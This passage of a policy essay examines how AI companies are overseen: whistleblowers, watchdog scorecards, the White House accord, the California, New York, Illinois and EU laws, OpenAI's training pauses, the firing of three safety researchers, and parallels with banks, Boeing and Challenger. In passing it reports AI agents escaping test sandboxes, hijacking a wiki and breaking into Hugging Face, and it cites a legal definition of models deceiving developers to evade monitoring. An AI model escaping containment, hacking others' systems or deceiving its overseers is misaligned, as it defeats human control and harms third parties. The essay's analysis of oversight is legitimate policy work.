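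On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, among the other witnesses. Coxon said that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI.

Izaguirre (2026) reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, also asked company representatives to put a number on the worst-case risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said that the exact figure didn't matter, because even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

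Coxon mostly offered an expert's judgement about where the industry was heading. That can be valuable, but the public can't check it as it could check the wiki's logs. Resigning also weakens oversight, because a former employee can't see what the company does next.

The council is considering a law that would give whistleblowers part of the fines from AI companies they expose. The American securities regulator already does this, paying between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. But SB 53's fines stop at $1 million per violation. If New York's were similar, a 30 per cent award would be at most $300,000 per violation, and a researcher at a leading AI company might have far more than that in company stock.

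Employees have other reasons to be cautious about speaking out. The Future of Life Institute found that, of nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Both scored at or near zero on how they investigate complaints and check that the system works. The institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and defended the decision in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The dismissals may also make their colleagues more reluctant to speak.

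### Donors and subpoenas

Watchdogs don't depend on AI companies for money, but most depend on donors, who have their own views and interests. The Future of Life Institute received $10 million from Elon Musk in 2015. It has since given Musk's AI company a failing grade, so the gift doesn't seem to have made it much more lenient. Other ties are harder to assess. One of the institute's seven graders, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a campaign group that has opposed OpenAI in court. The institute says it chose graders without conflicts of interest, but it keeps individual marks confidential, so readers can't tell whether leaving one grader out would change a result.

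OpenAI has questioned its critics' funding. In 2025, during its legal battle with Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project, demanding information about their funders and communications. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode supported.

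OpenAI said it sent the subpoenas to find out whether Musk was behind its critics. It had some reason to ask Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring. But its dispute with Musk is a much weaker reason to demand messages about a California safety bill. A large company can easily afford to send a subpoena, while a nonprofit with a handful of staff has to find a lawyer, and others may decide that criticising the company isn't worth the trouble.

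### Have companies changed anything?

There isn't much evidence that scorecards change what companies do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause while the Future of Life Institute was grading them. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the institute's index and stopped answering the survey. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework. The index may have encouraged Meta to publish it, but new American and European laws were about to require such documents anyway.

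Press investigations have done better. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Sam Altman apologised, and within days OpenAI began releasing former employees from the agreements. This specific change came too soon after the story to be a coincidence.

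The wiki investigation also led OpenAI to admit that its incident reporting needed to improve, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI had announced another sandbox escape, which had happened only the weekend before. This was faster than with the wiki, which OpenAI had kept quiet about for weeks, but one quick disclosure doesn't prove that its habits have changed.

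Coxon's influence is harder to separate from that month's other events. Public attention to AI risk surged after the resignation, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #81*, and Amodei and Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators four days later. But Amodei was also reacting to the Hugging Face break-in. The resignation probably made the companies act sooner, though they already had good reasons to act.

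The biggest change campaigners can claim some credit for is in OpenAI's structure. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from removing its nonprofit's control over the business. The next month OpenAI abandoned that part of its plan, saying it had listened to civic leaders and talked to both attorneys general. The campaigners' public case was persuasive, but it was also addressed to two officials who could take OpenAI to court.

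## The case that only law can make oversight bind

The attorneys general of California and Delaware won concessions from OpenAI because they could take it to court. Most people who check an AI company have no such power, and the company can withdraw the access or authority it has given them. Anthropic promised to pause if its protections fell behind, then removed the promise from its policy. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can overrule it. METR, Apollo and Transluce work at OpenAI under agreements that the company could decline to renew. Advocates of legislation conclude that staff, auditors and evaluators will restrain a company only if they have legal backing.

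A law would also help a company that wanted to be careful. Anthropic dropped its promise because it feared that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones. If every developer in a country has the same legal duty, none falls behind the others by meeting it.

Legal duties matter most when a company doesn't want to answer a question. Koch and two co-authors write that members of Congress asked OpenAI about other incidents involving its agents, and that OpenAI refused to tell them. A company that ignores a politician's letter risks some bad publicity, but ignoring a subpoena or a reporting law is much riskier.

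### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred to let the companies police themselves. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI) is one page of commitments and one of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 alongside executives from six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company committed to four layers of controls:

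1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models don't hack or access other systems "in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** The company empowers this team to ensure that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
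3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent organisation assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes a statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

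The design is sensible. It closely follows the three lines model banks use, adds an outsider, and covers training, so it applies even to models a company never sells. It also commits Meta and xAI, which had used outside assessors less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic.

None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything, and only the company can stop a release. The accord doesn't define independence either. Desai describes a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls, agrees to review them within a narrow scope, and then writes a favourable report. That developer and a rival that had hired a much tougher firm could both say they had kept their promise.

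There is also no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it morally binding and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were accepting responsibility.

A dispute two days later showed how little outsiders can do under such a pact. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, who had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, which they deny. If they are right, OpenAI punished people for the kind of cooperation it had just promised, but the accord gives nobody the authority to find out whether that happened.

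The federal government's reviews of new models are also voluntary, and their framework is confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. Until he does, the public can't tell what would make a model fail or whether failing has any consequence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main testing body, also relies on voluntary agreements. Hatheway points out that the center describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which is an odd role for an independent evaluator.

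### California's SB 53

California's law has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover how the company secures unreleased model weights and governs its internal use of models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This is one of the law's better features because it gives officials some information about models that the public may never see, although the company does the assessment and writes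 the summary itself.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), every frontier developer has to publish basics such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Only large developers have to add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and a description of how third parties were involved.

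SB 53 doesn't require developers to involve third parties. Developers must disclose the role of outside evaluators "if any", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) puts it, so a company that hired none can comply by reporting that. An earlier draft required annual audits by independent third parties, according to a summary by the bill-tracking service LegiPlex, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill became law.

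A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Otherwise, misbehaviour mainly counts if the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably have depended on whether the agents' behaviour met this second test.

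Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Brundage and colleagues estimate that one moderately thorough audit costs about that much. The law gives no official the power to delay or stop a release. It mainly makes some broken promises and false statements unlawful and protects some of the employees who report them. Because companies can be penalized for breaking some promises, the law also gives them another reason to promise less.

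### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with the same $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the trade publication The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. This office could matter more than the shorter deadline, because officials who do this work every day can learn which companies give evasive answers.

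The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's. A company could reasonably have complained that "unreasonable risk" was too vague to plan around, but the ban would have let a court decide whether a release was too dangerous. The final act leaves that decision to the company.

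Illinois went furthest on audits. Charnock and colleagues quote the central duty in SB 315, which is that large developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law. The governor signed it in July 2026, but the audits don't begin until 2028. At the recent rate of one major model about every 110 days, a leading company could release about five models between the signing and the start of 2028.

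These audits check only for compliance, which limits what they can find. The law requires a developer to publish its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and test its safeguards, but lets the developer decide what that approach is, so a company with weak standards could still pass. The developer also chooses the auditor. Even so, a mandatory annual audit is a clear improvement on one the company can cancel, and SB 315 gives the new auditing firms a reason to start hiring.

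### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is stricter than any of the American laws. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer's revenue makes no difference.

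The details are in a code of practice. Signing is voluntary, but it is the easiest way for a company to show that it obeys the act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early and couldn't find any. Because evaluators are scarce, companies could end up using the second exception often.

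The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Most of what companies disclose goes to the European Commission's AI Office. California law, by contrast, requires companies to publish their reports, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. The European approach lets officials see more sensitive material, but outsiders have to trust the officials.

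Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

That makes the Commission the only enforcer under these four laws with an explicit power to take a frontier model off the market. However, a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Hugging Face break-in, the most serious incident so far, happened during a test and mostly through an unreleased prototype, so the exemption might prevent the Commission from acting on it.

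### Governments that have taken action

The European Commission may soon find out whether the AI Act covers developers' tests of their own models. In October 2026 it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and into other people's systems. Anthropic has reported four such cases, according to Mascellino, and Meta has also disclosed an incident. Some lawyers think the act's research exemption protects the companies, The Next Web reported. If the lawyers are right, the EU would have to amend the act to cover such tests.

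California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI may have a good defence, but it will have to make it in front of a judge, and the state can ask the court to order the company to hand over documents. One advantage the state has over the nonprofits that sued OpenAI four days earlier is that California's unfair-competition law lets the attorney general sue without having lost money or property.

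Lawsuits are slow, though. California filed its suit four months after the break-in, and by then OpenAI had released more capable models. A court can punish a company for what it did in July and order it to behave differently, but it is poorly equipped to judge a model due out next month. The threat of a lawsuit probably restrains companies more, because it gives their lawyers a reason to side with the safety team. But it can also make lawyers resist an internal investigation for fear of what it will find, though OpenAI denies that this happened with the German wiki.

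### Proposals that go further

Demis Hassabis wants a US-led standards body, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to make testing of frontier models "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (July essay, quoted by Rubio-Licht).

FINRA, which stockbrokers fund through fees, writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine a broker or expel one from the industry. As a private body, it can hire specialists at better pay than the government offers and change its rules faster than a legislature could. But FINRA has power only because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. If an AI oversight body lacked that legal backing, a company that failed its tests could resign its membership and release the model anyway.

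Musk suggested that rival developers, including three or four of the leading Chinese companies, test each other's models before release. Competitors would have the expertise and a strong motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them, or to judge each other leniently in the hope of the same treatment.

The FRONTIER Act, the OpenAI-backed House bill that would make embedded evaluators compulsory, addresses the problem that a company can send its evaluators home. But a law that only required companies to host evaluators would still let companies limit their access, as OpenAI did when it signed contracts for much less than the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised. To be worth much, the law would have to specify what evaluators can see, whom they can talk to and what they can publish.

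Resident government inspectors, like those the United States already has at nuclear power stations, would be stronger still. Federal rules, which Charnock and colleagues cite as a precedent, require a plant's owner to give the inspectors free office space and immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way. Amodei and Altman used nearly the same phrase about access, but a plant owner who shut the inspectors out would be breaking the law and could lose its operating licence.

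Meat inspection, another of their precedents, works as a default hold. An American slaughterhouse can't sell meat across state lines until an inspector has passed it. Under a similar rule for AI, no company could release a frontier model, or perhaps use one internally, without an official's approval. None of the four laws requires this. Charnock and colleagues propose a more modest plan, in which embedded evaluators would take unresolved concerns to a government body. The government would need fewer experts under this plan, but it would still need the power to act on those concerns.

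### Do regulators know enough?

The usual objection to relying on law is that governments don't understand the technology well enough to police it. Hatheway, who favours independent testing, gives some of the best evidence for this. Private owners control nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. A regulator that can't check a company's answers will tend to accept them.

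This is a good reason not to let officials with a checklist decide whether a model is safe, but a weaker reason to have no legal duties. The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can hire good technical staff, and a law can make companies pay for outside experts. Some of the most useful questions, such as whether the monitors are switched on, aren't very technical, and the law could give inspectors a right to a true answer.

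A legislature also has to write its definitions in advance, and AI changes quickly. California's threshold of 10^26 operations measures how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. As methods improve, developers may be able to build equally capable models with less computing. Because the law also sets a revenue threshold, a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which sells almost nothing, would probably escape the duties that fall on large developers, however powerful its models became. California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year and can recommend changes, but the legislature would have to pass them.

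Mandatory audits can also turn into paperwork. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that without a clear division of responsibilities, evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise", and that third-party assessments had proved limited in finance and aviation. Illinois is at some risk of this, because an auditor who only has to confirm compliance may do little more than collect documents. Desai warns that assurance could also become too expensive for smaller developers, though the revenue threshold exempts them from the Illinois audits.

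### Rules that suit the companies

AI companies have the money and expertise to influence the rules they will have to follow. In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation the same week Altman met congressional leaders. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's proposals as "reverse federalism", meaning that federal law would adopt recent and pending state laws.

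That could be a good outcome. Companies have a fair complaint about the current rules, which already set different deadlines for reporting incidents in California, New York and the EU. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the cost of complying with inconsistent state laws as the reason for an executive order that Trump signed in December 2025. One strong federal law would be simpler for everybody.

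The danger is that a federal law would copy the states' modest requirements and stop the states from adding more. The administration's proposed framework would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Illinois might then lose its audits before the first one took place. A company that expects stricter state laws would have good reason to support a weak national law now.

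OpenAI's support for a bill doesn't make it a bad bill, and developers know things that legislators need to hear. But the companies that signed the White House accord are meeting to write the safety standards that their auditors may use. If Congress later makes those standards compulsory, the companies will largely have written their own rules.

Governments also have their own interests. Hatheway quotes the administration's stated aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in AI. An official who could block a release would face pressure from a president who wanted American companies to stay ahead of China, and might approve a model that a cautious safety officer would have held back, so it would be a mistake to give one federal agency all the power to enforce the law. California was able to sue OpenAI while the White House was praising the industry's self-policing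 because the state has its own laws and an attorney general who doesn't work for the president.

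## Does an employee's power to stop a release survive commercial pressure?

An AI company's safety staff work for the people who want to release the model. The company pays them, decides whether to promote them and can dismiss them. Critics of internal oversight argue that these ties make any authority to halt a release unreliable, no matter how firmly the company puts it in writing.

### What staff stand to lose

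Shares are probably the strongest tie between employees and the company's commercial success. AI companies pay researchers partly in stock, so a successful release makes most of the staff richer and a long delay could cost them a lot. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would soon release Astra, both it and Anthropic were preparing for stock-market listings that might break records. Anthropic has since gone public. A safety officer who delayed a flagship model just before a listing could cost almost every colleague money.

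Ambition and loyalty can also discourage a safety officer from stopping a release. The managers who want the launch may later decide on the officer's next job. Many people also join a company because they think it is more careful than its rivals, so they are open to the argument that any delay helps a less careful one. An officer who accepts that argument may approve a risky release in good faith.

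This objection can be overstated, because employees with shares also lose if a model causes a disaster, and many of them have pushed for caution. In July 2026 more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But an employee takes much less risk by signing a letter with that many colleagues than by refusing alone to approve a launch.

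An executive may not need to overrule that lone employee, since it is often easier to argue that the model falls just short of the danger threshold, or to change the rule that would have stopped its release.

### The OpenAI board and Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who made the decision were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and the only employee among them. Formally, they were in a stronger position than any safety officer, because the nonprofit controlled the business and no shareholder could vote them out.

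Altman was back within five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Sutskever signed their letter. Many employees had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board.

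People still disagree about whether safety had much to do with Altman's firing. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the firing for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development.

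This is only indirect evidence about halt authority, because the board wasn't trying to stop a release. It does show that a legal power may achieve little when the staff and the main investor both side with the chief executive. A safety officer with a veto would face the same people and have much less authority than the board had.

Altman also sat on the board's Safety and Security Committee at first. He left in September 2024, when OpenAI began calling the committee independent. Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI’s Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024) pointed out that its members were still all OpenAI directors.

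### Anthropic changes its own rule

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and nobody had to overrule a safety officer to do it. Under earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. So the officer responsible for carrying out the commitment was one of the two people who could propose dropping it. Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic had appointed to that post in 2024, publicly defended the change, telling TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher recounts.

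Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If staff had found that a model crossed certain thresholds, the company might have had to slow down while its rivals kept building. Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable judgements.

Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training runs would not accept commitments that cut their returns.

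Karnofsky's account partly supports both the critics and the company. Commercial pressure clearly reached the people doing the assessments. But if a strict rule tempts staff to underrate a model, they might assess it more honestly under a looser one. The officer could then no longer stop a release by citing a promise, and would have to persuade colleagues who want to go ahead.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

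OpenAI did stop work that summer, at some expense. After the Hugging Face break-in, it halted the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could run code or reach the internet through their tools. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced a pause on any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own framework required the slowdown, and that this might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks.

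According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

The pause came at a bad time for the business. Investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth, according to 刘's article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). Revenue had risen 18 per cent in the second quarter to $6.7 billion, but the operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic's revenue was far higher. Anthropic had also just argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its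 new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it monitored.

Altman said that OpenAI still expected to launch a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so it did little to delay the next source of revenue. Some online commenters suspected that a company might call a pause a safety measure when a training run was going badly. That is speculation, but 刘 notes that it is hard for anyone outside OpenAI to tell the two apart.

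OpenAI's announcements also don't name the person or committee that decided to pause. The company's leadership makes the final decision under the Preparedness Framework, so Altman or someone he had designated presumably approved it. Altman supported the pause in public, saying that the whole field needed shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). The pause is good evidence that an AI company can stop when its leaders agree, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a safety employee wanted to stop and the leaders didn't.

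Staff may also have had influence because they could quit. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. The company had already lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams there. If Freedman is right, OpenAI's leaders were responding partly to the same threat of departures that had brought Altman back in 2023. Researchers who are hard to replace can put pressure on a company without any formal power, but only if enough of them want the same thing at the same time.

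OpenAI paused training again in September after a model escaped a restricted training environment on the 20th, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The company was apparently willing to stop more than once, but the second escape came barely three weeks after it restarted its largest run under the new security rules.

### The dismissal of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

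About a week and a half after that escape, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story on 1 October, reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni studied whether people could keep monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Both had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

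The three gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X:

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, he said, and he had tried to follow policies that the company was still writing.
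- **Balesni** said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he did so in discussion with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
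- **Wang** said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she clicked on a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

They also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about Astra's design, and said the article had damaged their own work.

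OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, CBS News reported. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. But it gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

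We can't tell from this who is right. A company has to be able to discipline people who mishandle secrets, and safety researchers know some of the most dangerous secrets. OpenAI may also have evidence about former employees that it can't fairly publish. But Korbak says he got nothing in writing, and the three say they never had a chance to answer a rumour about a board-level memo. Meanwhile, the remaining staff have to guess what they can tell an outside evaluator, and the cautious ones will say less.

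None of the three could stop a release. But any official with that power depends on researchers like them to find the problem and describe it frankly. They had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four organisations it signed up in November. They had also feared that OpenAI would give outsiders much narrower access than Altman had promised, and they were largely right about that.

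### Fears about unreleased models

Later that month, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. The article drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the danger was.

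OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. Amodei had similarly promised, after the company's stock-market debut, not to yield to pressure from business or politicians, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026).

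Anonymous interviews can't show how many employees share these fears, and the fears don't prove that executives have ignored warnings. The New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed warnings before the summer's hacks is more direct evidence. Still, it's a bad sign that people who know these companies' safety procedures well don't expect the procedures to withstand commercial pressure.

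Mills also describes a debate about whether companies should keep their strongest models internal permanently. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but a safety officer who could only block releases would have no power to stop the company from using the model itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Risk managers at American banks

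AI companies provide only a few years of evidence. Banks have employed people to restrain profitable colleagues for much longer, and economists have measured the results.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent the risk managers were at large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among its five best-paid people, and if the officer's pay was close to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included directors with banking experience. For the 2010 version of the paper, they collected the information by hand for the 74 largest listed companies.

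Between 1995 and 2010, banks that scored higher on the index in one year had lower tail risk in the next, meaning roughly that their shares lost less on the worst 5 per cent of trading days. They also earned a higher return on their assets. Banks that scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and did better during it.

This is encouraging for internal oversight, because these risk managers had the same conflict of interest as an AI company's safety staff. The bank paid them, and high pay counts as a sign of strength in the index, on the reasonable assumption that traders are more likely to listen to someone who ranks near the chief executive.

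But the study can't show that strong risk managers caused the lower risk. A cautious board might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the board's caution could explain the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted for differences between banks that stay constant over time, which addresses part of this problem, but not the case where a bank became more cautious and strengthened its risk department in the same year.

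Banks also differ from AI companies in whose losses their risk staff try to prevent. René Stulz, a finance professor, argues in *Governance, Risk Management, and Risktaking in Banks* that risk managers at a well-run bank help it take the amount of risk that is best for shareholders, within legal and regulatory limits, rather than minimize its total risk. A bank's shareholders lose money when its loans go bad, so they have a reason to want a strong risk officer. If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the company. An AI safety officer therefore has to protect outsiders as well as the employer, and can expect less support from investors than a bank's risk officer gets.

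### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

One response is to give an employee a duty to the government. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on aircraft makers' own engineers to check parts of their designs on its behalf. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing chose these engineers itself, and they reported to Boeing managers. Boeing had about 1,500 of them by the time of the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

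The crashes involved software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS went wrong in a simulator in 2012, and called the result catastrophic. Several engineers acting for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. The report also described a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the engineers who answered had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

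The committee did not show that pressure caused those particular engineers to stay silent. They may not have understood how much the test mattered, since Boeing's assumptions about pilots' reaction times were wrong in several places. But under the arrangement, they owed a legal duty to one organisation while working for another.

Congress tried to fix this in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the engineers individually and making it illegal for Boeing's supervisors to interfere with their work. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had requested reported that Boeing's new structure had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide whom the company lays off first.

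### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the launch of Challenger. They told NASA that cold weather might stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working, and recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C). The forecast was for temperatures below freezing. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol asked for a break to talk privately.

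During the break a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then voted among themselves and recommended a launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so another Thiokol executive signed it. The shuttle broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

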